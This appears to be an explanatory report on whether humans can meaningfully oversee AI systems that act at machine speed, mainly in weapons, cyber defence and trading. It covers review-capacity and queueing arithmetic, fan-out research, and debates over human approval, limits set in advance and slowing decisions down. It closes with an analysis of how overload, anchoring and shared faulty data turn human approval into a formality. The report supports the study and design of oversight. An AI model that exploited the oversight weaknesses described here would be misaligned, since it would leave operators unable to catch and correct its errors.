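# Human control of AI decisions made at machine speed: what the evidence from escalating situations shows

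## What human control means when the machine is faster than the operator

Armed forces, trading firms and network-security teams use software that detects events, ranks them and recommends a response. Some of this software also carries out the response. These organisations usually assign a person to approve or supervise the software's actions and catch mistakes before they do harm. That job becomes difficult when the software works faster than the person.

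Suppose air-defence software classifies a radar track as an incoming missile and recommends firing, and the operator has fifteen seconds to accept or reject the recommendation. Before the fifteen seconds are up, three more tracks appear, each with its own recommendation and deadline. The operator formally decides all four engagements but has time to examine perhaps one.

This software runs at machine speed, meaning it completes actions faster than a person can examine them. The fifteen seconds are the decision window, the time between a recommendation and the last moment a person can change what happens. To use the window well, the operator needs situation awareness, an understanding of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to follow. Escalation, an intended or unintended rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, makes this harder because recommendations arrive more often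 and the operator has less time for each one.

### Decision support, supervised autonomy and full autonomy

People use the term "autonomous weapons" for very different systems. Confusing these systems can lead to dangerous errors in deployment, according to a 2026 article on Just Security, a law and policy site. One way to distinguish them is to ask what happens if the operator does nothing.

A decision-support system analyses data and recommends actions, leaving the formal decision to a person. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) lists military versions that identify enemy forces, route units and set priorities for medical care. If such a system feeds a weapon, a human is "in the loop", meaning that the system cannot act until a person approves the particular action. Under supervised autonomy, a human is "on the loop", meaning that the system acts by itself while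 a person watches and can stop it. An operator who falls behind therefore delays the action in the first case but fails to stop it in the second. Under full autonomy, nobody can stop the individual action. Both delay and inattention can kill people, since a late interception lets the missile land and an unexamined one may hit an airliner.

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, sorts weapons by the operator's role. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. A missile that guides itself after launch still counts, because a person picked the target. A supervised weapon lets operators monitor and halt an engagement. A fully autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further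 human intervention.

Targeting software is hard to place in these categories because it fires nothing but can determine which targets a commander sees. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike is itself a weapon system. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. Which category the software fits also depends on how people use it. If an operator approves every recommendation within seconds and never checks one, a system with a human in the loop behaves much like one that fires by itself.

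People can also exercise control before the system runs by setting limits on targets, area, time or size of action, which the system then enforces by itself. Directive 3000.09 contains a version of this, requiring a weapon to complete its engagements within a time frame and area that fit the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or obtain further input from the operator. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes five levels of autonomy, with human authority exercised earlier as autonomy increases. At the lowest level, a person interprets the output and decides directly, while at the highest, human influence comes from testing before deployment, doctrine and institutional rules.

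Governments disagree about how much of this counts as control. In law and ethics, "meaningful human control" is the standard that people must have real influence over a use of force and be answerable for it. British defence policy uses the phrase, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-education site. The US directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Congressional Research Service interprets this as covering decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without requiring manual control.

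*The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives a reason to prefer the looser wording. The US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch from a carrier, because manual correction makes a crash more likely. This is a good example of a pilot staying responsible without direct control, but unlike an escalating battle, a catapult launch is a short, standard manoeuvre that engineers can program in detail.

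### What a reviewer needs in order to change the outcome

A reviewer needs enough time to examine the recommendation, information from sources besides the system that made it, and the authority to refuse or stop the action. If any of these is missing, oversight is nominal, meaning the reviewer is formally responsible but cannot change what happens.

Suppose an operator needs forty seconds to check a radar track properly. With only fifteen seconds, the operator has to guess. With ten minutes but no information beyond the software's own classification, the operator still cannot tell whether that classification is right. A second radar, a radio call to the aircraft or a list of scheduled flights might show whether it is. But even an operator who has the time and the flight list, and concludes that the track is an airliner, cannot change the outcome if standing orders require firing on whatever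 the software marks as hostile.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) arrive at similar conditions, drawing partly on the philosophy of moral responsibility. They require an overseer to have causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation to know what to do and when, self-control, and fitting intentions. Requiring causal power rules out what they call pseudo-options, such as a broken stop button or a workplace that by default ignores what the overseer does. They don't list time as a separate condition, but a short decision window undermines both knowledge and causal power because the operator can't find out what is wrong or act on it before the window closes.

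Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, list available time among the organisational factors on which oversight depends. They warn that a badly designed arrangement creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. They also distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone halts or corrects a single output, from systemic oversight, in which developers watch performance over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign the system. Systemic oversight can prevent later mistakes, but it comes too late to correct the decision an operator is currently facing.

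A reviewer who has time, information and authority can still decide badly. Automation bias means relying on an automated recommendation more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues divide it into errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system raised no alert. Algorithm aversion means rejecting an automated recommendation that is correct. A high override rate is therefore no better evidence of real oversight than a high approval rate, unless someone knows how often the system was right.

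### The arithmetic of review capacity

Simple arithmetic can show whether reviewers have enough time. Review capacity is the number of decisions a given staff can properly examine in a given time. Suppose λ decisions arrive per minute, each takes s minutes to review, and n reviewers share the work. The arrivals create λs minutes of work every minute, and the staff can supply n minutes of it:

load = λs/n

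Reviewers keep up on average when the ratio of incoming work to the work they can finish in the same time is below 1, but above 1 the backlog keeps growing for as long as the arrivals continue.

In a hypothetical example, a system produces 1,000 recommendations a day and a proper review takes 10 minutes. Reviewing them all would take 21 people working eight-hour shifts. At 20 seconds per review, one person could get through them in under six hours, and a person would still have approved every recommendation.

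How much do the 20-second reviews miss? Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, a mathematical model of people checking AI output, assume that the chance of missing an error after a review of length r is

p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞)e^(−κr)

where p₀ is the chance with no review, p∞ is the chance that remains however long the review lasts, and κ is the reviewer's skill. Each extra minute catches fewer errors than the one before. Suppose ten minutes of review catches 90% of the errors that review can catch. On this curve, 20 seconds catches about 7% of them. The curve is an assumption, not a measurement, and real reviewers will do better if errors are obvious at a glance and worse if it takes a minute just to open the file.

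Even with a load below 1, some decisions may wait too long. Arrivals are irregular and some cases take longer than others, so queues form even when the staff has spare time on average. For random arrivals, Bartolucci and Vivo use a standard result from queueing theory, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula. With the staff treated as a single reviewer working n times as fast, it gives

average wait = load/(1 − load) × (1 + c²)/2 × s/n

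where c measures how much review times vary (their standard deviation divided by their mean). Take one operator, ten-second reviews and c = 1. At a load of 0.5, a recommendation waits ten seconds on average before the operator looks at it. At 0.9 it waits 90 seconds, and at 0.99 more than 16 minutes. If the decision window is one minute, an operator with a load of 0.9 is already too slow for the average case, despite being idle a tenth of the time.

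Averages are even less useful during escalation, because alerts come in bunches. Suppose 60 alerts arrive at once, each takes ten seconds to check, and each must be decided within a minute. Checking them all would take one operator ten minutes. If nothing else arrived that hour, this would be only 17% of the operator's time, and a staffing plan based on hourly averages would show plenty of spare capacity. But the operator can check only six alerts before the minute is up. The other 54 lapse if the operator is in the loop, or go ahead unreviewed if the operator is on the loop.

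*Reverse to Advance* (2026), a study of robot training, includes a similar caution. It estimates from timings of a single robot on four tasks that one operator overseeing ten robots would be busy 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task, but notes that these averages do not bound the number of simultaneous alerts or the waiting times. It proposes pausing a robot until the operator is free, but pausing would not help against an incoming missile.

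An organisation with too much to review can reduce λ, increase n or reduce s. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for companies that deploy AI agents, recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer. When the load exceeds it, the organisation should slow the system, pause less important agents or add reviewers. Each of these slows the work or costs money. Shortening reviews does neither at first, and Bartolucci and Vivo show that it can be the rational response to congestion, because time spent on one item delays every other item in the queue. The best policy in their model is to check fewer outputs and spend less time on each. The load may then fall below 1 again, but only because s is smaller.

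### How many machines one person can supervise

Researchers in human-robot interaction have worked on a related problem since the early 2000s: how many robots can one person run at once? Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, called this number fan-out. Neglect time (NT) is how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person then needs to get it working well again. Each robot takes up IT/(IT + NT) of the person's time, and the inverse of that fraction is the number of robots that fills all of it:

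fan-out = (IT + NT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) explain the "plus one" in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*. If three interactions fit into one robot's neglect time, the person can serve three other robots while ignoring the first, for a total of four robots.

The formula matches the load formula with one reviewer and a load of exactly 1, so it leaves the person no spare time. It assumes that the robots are identical and independent, and Crandall and colleagues present the result as an upper bound. For a mixed team, they give a stricter test, which requires each robot's neglect time to be long enough for the person to deal with all the others.

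Measurements have mostly lowered estimates of how many robots one person can control. In simulations by Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, neglect times were much shorter in actual use than when measured in advance, because people saw a robot heading for a dead end and stepped in early, or did not trust it to solve small problems. They replaced neglect time with activity time, the period for which a robot works effectively after a command, and argued that interaction time should grow with the number of robots, since the person has to choose which one needs attention and then recall what it was doing. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) added waiting times to a model of one operator with several drones, and predicted capacity fell by up to 67%. Loss of situation awareness was the main source of delay. Predicted capacity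 fell by 36% even in a highly automated system where the operator managed only exceptions. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) tested the two most common versions of the formula and found that both overestimate how many robots one person can control.

Designers still use fan-out, the number of machines one operator can handle at once. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of an interface for drone fleets, found that about 263 seconds passed between the times a drone needed its pilot and that each interaction lasted roughly 5 to 51 seconds, which works out to around ten drones per pilot. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), on military swarms, cites earlier work in which one operator commanded eight to twelve robots, and notes that commanding a whole group at once raises the limit. A group command saves attention because the operator no longer considers each robot separately, so a high fan-out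 is not evidence that anyone examined the individual actions. Software developers who supervise several AI coding agents have a similar problem. In a trial with 16 participants, the interface in *ParallelPilot* (2026) let people run more agents and finish more work, but they did not always know how to steer an agent that needed their input.

Fan-out also changes with the situation. Olsen and Goodrich note that a robot's neglect time depends on the complexity of its task, so a robot facing more obstacles needs help sooner. Suppose that in calm conditions a drone can run for 180 seconds between interactions of 20 seconds. One person can then supervise ten drones. If a crisis cuts the neglect time to 30 seconds and lengthens each interaction to 30, the same person can supervise only two, leaving the other eight in the air unsupervised.

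## Three views on where the human decision belongs

When one person cannot examine every action, an organisation can require approval for each one anyway and try to improve the reviewer's performance. It can also have people set limits in advance and let the machine act within them, or slow the machine to a pace that people can match. Soldiers, lawyers and officials have defended each policy, mostly in arguments about weapons, and many favour different policies for different tasks.

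### Keeping a person's approval on each action

In August 2009, Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in a 27-hour firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts suggested that enemy fighters were closing in, and his snipers and machine-gun team both reported movement. Ramos gave permission to fire, but the platoon fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

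Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, still argues against giving such decisions to a machine. Ramos writes that software might have helped by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions, but that a person should decide. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Soldiers work out which from the child's behaviour and surroundings, while software compares pixels with patterns from its training and produces a probability. Ramos limits the argument to close ground combat and accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse them.

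The firefight supports the case for human accountability more than the case for human judgment. Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were his, which no machine could have done. But an experienced officer with several sources of information got it wrong.

Lawyers also emphasise accountability. *Algorithms of war* (Stewart and Hinds, 2023), written for the International Committee of the Red Cross, argues that individuals and their commanders have the duty to obey the laws of war, so software can inform a decision that puts lives at risk but cannot replace the person's judgment. *Artificial intelligence in military decision making* (Zhou and Greipl, 2024) warns that decision-support systems may erode this judgment even when a person formally decides. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, US commanders similarly distinguish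 AI that supports the kill chain (the steps from finding a target to striking it) from AI that controls it.

War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, argues that a team of people and machines can draw on the strengths of both because each has valuable abilities the other will never replicate. The claim that machines will never replicate some human decision-making abilities is a risky forecast about technology. The case for human approval requires only that today's reviewers notice some things that today's software misses.

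Defenders of human approval propose to counter automation bias by training operators to match their trust in a system to its accuracy. Kahn, who thinks that merely having a human in the loop creates a false sense of security, argues that armed forces are well placed to do this training because they can control their users through testing, doctrine and drill more than companies can. The foreword to Pfaff's *Fighting with Data* (2026), from the US Army War College, calls for systems that show their uncertainty and encourage people to question them.

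Training may not reach the senior leaders who most need it. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive on autonomous weapons, tells Schneider that he worries less about drones than about senior leaders who trust AI tools too much. His reason is that the procedures, training and incentives that apply to troops in the field do not necessarily apply to their superiors.

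Critics also say the argument overrates people. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, objects that opponents of these weapons imagine a soldier who perceives the world accurately and reasons well, then fault the machine for falling short of that ideal. In a reply, Bo disputes the claim that autonomous weapons will be far more accurate than people and argues that the comparison is flawed. For an approval rule, the more relevant question is whether a machine with a reviewer makes fewer harmful mistakes than the same machine without one. A reviewer who is less accurate than the machine can still help if the two make different mistakes.

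### Letting the machine act within limits set in advance

Some threats arrive too fast for a person to review each shot. When more missiles approach a warship than its crew can handle, an operator can switch the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun, to a mode in which it selects and shoots at them by itself. The human decision is when and where to switch this mode on, so that anything the gun fires at is likely to be a threat. Horowitz told Schneider that about 40 militaries have used autonomous weapons of some kind since the early 1980s.

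Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, applied the same reasoning to newer weapons in March 2026. In an interview covered in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he described a scenario with 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He said a human operator might not be able to tell by eye what to shoot at, and that an automated interception would carry little risk because it would happen in space. His other example was a laser that shoots down drones over a base where soldiers are sleeping.

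An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, explains what goes wrong if an armed force keeps the approval step in such cases. Redoing the machine's analysis removes most of the benefit of using it, but a reviewer who doesn't redo it can only check whether the answer looks roughly right. That check can catch obvious errors, including some that software is bad at recognising. Under pressure, however, the reviewer can end up merely signing off, which leaves the force with a slower system that is no safer. The article argues that the force should either make the review real, by slowing the system or narrowing its task, or admit that the system is autonomous and build controls to match.

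In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Michael Santoro, a management professor at Santa Clara University, says he thinks political and military leaders should decide beforehand, through doctrine and rules of engagement, how many errors of one kind to accept in order to avoid another. Suppose intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers see one. If they fire at every white van they will kill civilians, and if they never fire they will miss an attacker. Nobody can eliminate both errors, and in his view a frightened or exhausted operator will choose between them inconsistently.

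In a hypothetical case, a system makes 1,000 recommendations to fire, of which 50 are wrong. A hurried reviewer catches 20 of the 50 but also rejects 48 of the 950 correct ones. If the targets are buildings, the review is probably worthwhile, since it prevents 20 wrongful strikes and the staff can look at the 48 again the next day. If the targets are incoming missiles, the review lets 48 of them through, though it could still be worth keeping if one of the 20 wrong targets it caught was an airliner.

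Santoro replies to Ramos's point about context that if soldiers judge a van by its movements, timing and surroundings, engineers can in principle build those cues into a model. If the situation is too new for the model, Santoro doubts that one person under extreme pressure will do better. The first argument shows only that a future system could use the cues, but a commander has to decide whether the system already in the field does. In the second, Santoro leaves out that a person who does not understand a situation can sometimes wait or ask someone. Santoro mainly objects, though, to overrides by operators who have no more information than the system. That objection does not cover a soldier who can see the van when the software has only a radar track.

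Santoro would keep people involved during the operation to watch for signs that the whole system is failing, such as a drift in the pattern of engagements, instead of judging each shot. This is more manageable, but people would catch problems later. If a fault causes one engagement in ten to go wrong, the first mistake comes after ten engagements on average, and the monitors may not learn of it until well after that.

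What would the advance decisions look like? Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, another US Army War College study, proposes four requirements for weapons that select and engage targets by themselves:

- **Certification:** the staff who plan or launch such missions complete specialised training and hold a qualification for it.
- **Authority:** policy states which commanders may release which weapons, with the riskiest systems reserved for higher levels. Lawful planning by a certified staff then counts as the required human judgment.
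- **Restrictions:** planners fill in a checklist that covers flight paths, engagement areas, permitted targets and how long the weapon may operate without human contact.
- **Accountability:** commanders answer for the missions they authorise, and the armed forces investigate unintended attacks and share the findings, much as they do with aviation accidents.

The restrictions could forbid attacks on people, or on wheeled vehicles that look like civilian ones. The safest version of Deveraux's proposal would confine the weapons to unmistakable targets such as tracked vehicles and air-defence systems, but Deveraux doesn't want this limit because it would make the weapons much less useful.

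Deveraux redefines the loop as well. People design the weapon, give it a mission and choose where to use it, so on this account they are always in control. This puts responsibility where many of the important decisions happen. But if every weapon that people build and launch is under human control by definition, the term "human control" no longer separates a well-restricted weapon from a reckless one. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) offers a less sweeping version of the idea. It would have people command the mission instead of controlling how a task is carried out, on the grounds that direct control cancels the advantage of a fast machine.

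### How narrow the careful case for autonomy is

The more careful advocates of autonomy would let machines make only some decisions. The Cipher Brief article, which is "not a blanket case for autonomy", argues that people should keep making most defence decisions. It starts with cyber defence, where a mistake is less likely to kill anyone, and calls for rules based on whether an action is reversible and whether its effects are contained. Under such rules, automatically patching an isolated computer would be much easier to justify than automatically choosing people to kill.

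Michael's two examples are both narrow cases in which the target is an object already on its way to do harm, few bystanders are near it, and waiting means being hit. Deveraux treats defence against incoming missiles as a separate category, a generally accepted necessity. The Modern War Institute's *Strategic Centaurs* argues that machine-led fighting may suit the tactical and operational levels of war, but that the strategic level requires "centaurs", teams of people and AI, because data cannot fully capture the moral questions.

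The three views overlap in places, and almost nobody in this debate wants a person to approve each interception of a rocket already in flight. Ramos, who wants a human decision in ground combat, allows autonomy in structured airspace. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, from the US advocacy group ARI, proposes a five-second minimum between a lethal recommendation and an attack, but exempts systems that destroy incoming rockets in milliseconds.

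Keeping the class narrow is harder once people have accepted it. According to SecurityWeek, Michael said the AI company Anthropic offered exceptions to its usage limits for the hypersonic missile and then for a drone swarm. Michael rejected this because nobody could predict every use over the next 20 years, and the Pentagon instead asked for permission to make "all lawful use" of the technology. Anthropic refused, saying current AI systems were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. It also disputed parts of Michael's account. The missile example is a persuasive case for a missile exception, but not for the general permission the Pentagon wanted.

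Other writers openly defend a broader class. Deptula, in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that well-designed autonomous weapons with suitable controls will make the use of force more ethical, and that a ban would be counterproductive. Older systems are weak support for that claim, because decades of experience with a gun that shoots at incoming missiles provides little evidence about software that picks targets in a city. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points out that earlier autonomous systems had a more limited job, while armed forces are now putting modern AI into a much wider range of operations.

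### Slowing the decision to a pace people can match

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, distinguish between inherent and induced scarcity of time. Scarcity is inherent when events outside the organisation's control, such as an incoming missile, set the time available for a decision. It is induced when the organisation shortens that time itself, for example by expecting staff to approve targets as fast as software can produce them.

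Nuclear early warning is their main example of inherent scarcity. A missile typically takes less than 30 minutes to reach its target, and leaders must use that time to decide whether the warning is real and how to respond. Supporters of AI in early warning hope that faster analysis of sensor data will leave leaders more of the half hour. Amoroso and colleagues think checking the AI may use up the time it saves. In symbols, if analysis used to take *a* minutes, the AI takes *b* minutes and checking its output takes an extra *v* minutes, then

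time gained = a − b − v

Suppose the AI cuts an eight-minute analysis to one minute. If people need ten extra minutes to confirm the result, they have lost three.

Amoroso and colleagues give several reasons why *v* could be large. A system's overall accuracy in tests cannot show whether this particular alarm is right. AI systems also make mistakes that people would easily avoid, and researchers have found ways to provoke them deliberately. It is often hard to find out why a system reached its conclusion.

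Even a very low error rate does not remove the need to check. A system that assessed the sky once a minute and wrongly reported an attack once in a million assessments would produce a false alarm about every two years. No country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack, so every alarm so far would have been false. But existing sensors need checking too, so the argument depends on how much *extra* time the AI's output requires. An AI system that worked as a second, independent source might shorten the check.

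Their example of induced scarcity is Israel's use of target-generating software in Gaza, where, according to journalists' anonymous sources, superiors judged staff by the number of targets they produced. The time pressure came from this demand for targets rather than from an incoming missile. Adding reviewers or generating fewer recommendations would have allowed more time for each case, though the target list would have been shorter.

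In many real cases, both physical limits and earlier human choices constrain the decision. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, describes aircraft with only minutes of fuel left and an AI system that highlights a single building. The fuel limit is physical, but somebody chose when to send the aircraft and how the software would present the options. Talbert blames the narrowing of choices mainly on institutions that prize volume and tempo. Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, also warns that judgment becomes a procedure where success means speed and scale. Marijan wants commanders to have enough time, training and authority to question a recommendation instead of just approving it.

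Stewart and Hinds explain why extra time helps. Armed forces estimate the risk to civilians partly from the "pattern of life", the times and routes by which people move through an area. Computers can't speed up this observation, because observers have to wait for people to move. After a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the head of Central Command said that the force had lacked "the luxury of time" for such observation. A delay may also let commanders warn residents, find another plan or decide not to attack.

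Stewart and Hinds doubt that AI could create this time by speeding up everything before the final decision, because planners learn about a situation by working through the plan. Someone who receives a finished recommendation has more time left but understands less about the place, the enemy and the alternatives. This is a good objection to automating the planning itself, but a weaker one to automating routine searches, because a planner would learn little from, for example, finding every earlier photograph of a building.

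Oxford Political Review's *Governing Acceleration* (2026) proposes structured delays and compulsory review before an action crosses an escalation threshold. It treats delay as part of political control, because leaders who have only minutes cannot debate whether to fight at all. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues on moral grounds that highly systematic killing, done quickly and at scale, can lead to more violence, an argument that would apply even to accurate systems.

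Civilian organisations also face an induced scarcity of time. AI companies increasingly use AI to build AI, and *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes the shortage of time to check that work as partly a choice made under competitive pressure. A company could wait for its reviewers, but it would fear falling behind rivals that didn't wait.

### The reply that an adversary will not slow down

Armed forces have a stronger form of the same fear. If one side waits for human approval and the other lets its machines act without it, the second may strike several times before the first responds. The Modern War Institute's *Fighting for Seconds* predicts that commanders who once had ample time will have to decide in seconds. The Cipher Brief article argues that even a person with excellent AI support is orders of magnitude slower than a fully automated opponent.

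Its best evidence comes from cyber security. The Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker, measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that uses it. The average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. A defender who takes a week to approve a repair will often be too late. But a ten-minute review fits within a day, so the figures so far support speeding up human approval more clearly than removing it. The argument for automatic repair would be much stronger if the average fell to one minute, which the tracker projects will happen by 2028.

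US policy is to compete on speed. In a 2026 memorandum for the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He was mainly discussing how fast the armed forces should adopt AI. A force could install a new model within 30 days of its release, as the memorandum requires, and still give its staff an hour to review each planned strike.

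How much an adversary's speed matters depends on the task. A fast attack on a ship limits how long the crew has to decide, but not how long an office elsewhere can spend reviewing a list of buildings to bomb next week. A mobile missile launcher falls in between because it may leave before the review ends, so commanders have to weigh the risk of losing the target against the risk of a wrongful strike.

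The reply still exposes a problem with the distinction between inherent and induced scarcity. Two rivals can create the pressure together, each speeding up because the other has. The scarcity is induced for the pair, since both could agree to slow down, but it is close to inherent for either one alone, because slowing down unilaterally does not lengthen the time the other side allows. ARI concedes this about its own proposal, saying that even a five-second pause will be a disadvantage if China or Russia fields weapons that fire at machine speed.

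Amoroso and colleagues therefore want a treaty, though they admit the prospects are poor and suggest national doctrine and military manuals as the second-best option. A treaty on decision speed would also be hard to verify, since a government could remove a pause by changing a few lines of code. Unilateral restraint is most practical where the other side's speed matters least, as in planned strikes on fixed targets.

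### What evidence would change each side's mind

Everyone in this debate assumes something about whether people can catch a machine's errors in seconds. An experiment can test those assumptions by planting errors among correct recommendations, giving trained operators a realistic deadline, and counting both the errors they catch and the correct recommendations they reject. If the operators did no better than the machine alone, defenders of human approval would have little reason to require it at that speed. If they caught most of the errors and rejected few correct recommendations, Santoro would have to abandon the claim that late human intervention is the least trustworthy safeguard. The experiment should also vary whether operators have information the machine lacks, because Santoro and Ramos seem to have different cases in mind.

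Records of past decisions are a better test than laboratory experiments of whether the time pressure is real. For each decision, investigators could ask what would have happened if the reviewer had taken another ten minutes. If most targets would still have been there and no one on the reviewer's own side would have been harmed, advocates of autonomy could no longer use speed to justify skipping the review. If the delay would usually have led to deaths or let the target escape, those who want to slow down would have to accept either automation for that task or those losses.

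People who favour a slower pace also believe that speed causes escalation. Crisis simulations can test this by changing only the decision time. If faster decisions turn out no more likely to escalate a crisis, the case for delay would rest on protecting civilians and on the moral objection to killing at scale. If they turn out much more likely to do so, the case for matching an adversary's speed would be weaker, since both sides would face a greater risk of a war that neither wanted.

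The useful evidence about limits set in advance comes from conditions that their designers did not foresee. If a trading system or a weapon stops at its limit in such conditions, before doing serious harm, defenders of approval should be willing to use such limits more widely. Accidents that happen while a system is within its limits would count heavily against Santoro and Deveraux's view. A weapon can stay in its assigned area, attack only objects it classifies as a permitted type and still destroy an airliner, because the limit on targets depends on the weapon's own classification, which can be wrong.

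Better design might make human review work where it now fails. If training or a clearer display helped operators catch many more errors in the same few seconds, the dilemma in The Cipher Brief article would be much less serious, because a reviewer could add something without redoing all of the machine's work. If only extra time helped, the case for slowing down would be stronger wherever the deadline is a choice. If even extra time made little difference, slowing the machine would do little to improve review, and supporters of both human approval and delay would have to rely on testing and limits set beforehand.

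## How human approval becomes a formality

When human review becomes a formality, the organisation has seldom intended it. Review usually gets worse gradually while the written procedure stays the same, so the log still contains a human approval for every action. Each cause takes away the reviewer's time, information or authority, and most leave traces that an outsider such as an auditor could find.

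### Overload and the shortcuts it produces

When recommendations arrive faster than staff can examine them, reviewers take shortcuts. They may defer the hard cases, which then lapse or go ahead automatically, or they may bundle cases, for example by approving twenty targets as one package after reading a summary. Bundling saves time, but the person who signs knows little about any single target. Hill and Gerras (2024) point out in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* that it also turns a human in the loop into a human on the loop, even if the organisation still describes the person as in the loop.

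*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends tracking figures that would reveal overload, including queue age, approvals per hour, time per item and the override rate. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add two warning signs: review times that fall while the approval rate stays constant, and review times that don't rise for more complex cases. Faster reviews might also mean that staff have learned the job. To find out, an auditor could have people judge past cases with ample time, then compare their answers with what reviewers catch under a normal load.

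Hill and Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, argue that overload eventually makes people dishonest, and partly for that reason reject the usual case for human-machine teams. They illustrate this with an episode of the sitcom *I Love Lucy* in which Lucy and a friend wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt that keeps speeding up. Lucy first sets the unwrapped chocolates aside, where anyone can see them. When the pile grows, she stuffs them into her hat and blouse. The supervisor finds no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to run faster.

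On this account, a war full of sensors and autonomous weapons demands fast, complex decisions, and the people who have to make them become a bottleneck. They notice that they aren't doing what they are supposed to do, and the discomfort pushes them to close the gap. Their colleagues are too overloaded to help, and military culture discourages giving up, so they improvise. They bundle decisions, defer to the AI, or change the software's settings without permission, perhaps to show less data on the screen or to let the system handle more cases alone. Some hide what they have done. An auditor could look for unauthorised changes to settings that cluster in busy periods.

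Hill and Gerras support this argument with psychological theory, the sitcom and two anonymous accounts from Israeli users of targeting software, but not with measurements. One account describes hasty approval and the other an endless supply of targets, but neither describes deception. The most persuasive part of the argument is that a commander who sees only that staff have cleared the queue may mistakenly conclude that they can handle more.

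### Judging an answer that is already on the screen

A reviewer with plenty of time may still add little. One reason, according to *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) by Mica Endsley, an engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, is that people tend to start from a system's recommendation instead of forming their own view. They then gather information to agree or disagree with it, which encourages confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits what one already believes. An analyst asked "is this a missile launcher?" will look at a photograph differently from one asked "what is this vehicle?"

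When reviewers anchor on the system's recommendation, the organisation loses the information their own assessment would have provided. An organisation can detect anchoring by having reviewers record their judgment in some cases before they see the recommendation. If, for example, they disagree with the system in 15% of those cases but in only 3% of similar cases where they see its answer first, the recommendation is influencing their judgment. This may improve their decisions if the system is more accurate than they are, so the organisation also needs to know the right answer in at least some cases.

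Even a reviewer who resists anchoring may check a recommendation against the same faulty data that produced it. Suppose a database still lists a clinic as a barracks. The software recommends the building as a target, and the reviewer opens the building's file and reads "barracks". The reviewer has confirmed that the software read the database correctly, but not that the building is a barracks.

If a system makes E wrong recommendations, a share d of the errors comes from data that the reviewer also relies on, and the reviewer misses a share q of the rest, then

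errors that get through = E × [d + (1 − d)q]

If a reviewer misses 20% of the errors they could catch (q = 0.2), 10 of 50 wrong recommendations get through when none of the errors comes from shared data. If 60% do, 34 get through, because the reviewer misses all 30 of those and 4 of the other 20. More time would reduce q, but even a perfect reviewer would let the 30 pass. In Bartolucci and Vivo's curve, errors from shared data belong to p∞, the part that remains however long the review lasts.

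The evidence reviewers open before approving a decision is a good indication of whether their approval has become a formality. If they never consult anything outside the system, they are checking only whether its output is consistent with itself. Adding a second AI model as a checker may not help, because its errors can correlate with those of the system it evaluates, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns.

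### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, identified a more basic difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The paper drew mainly on industrial process plants, where computers kept temperatures and flows on target while operators watched.

The argument starts with a designer who considers operators unreliable and automates as much as possible. Designers also make mistakes, and they leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator usually has two jobs left, watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

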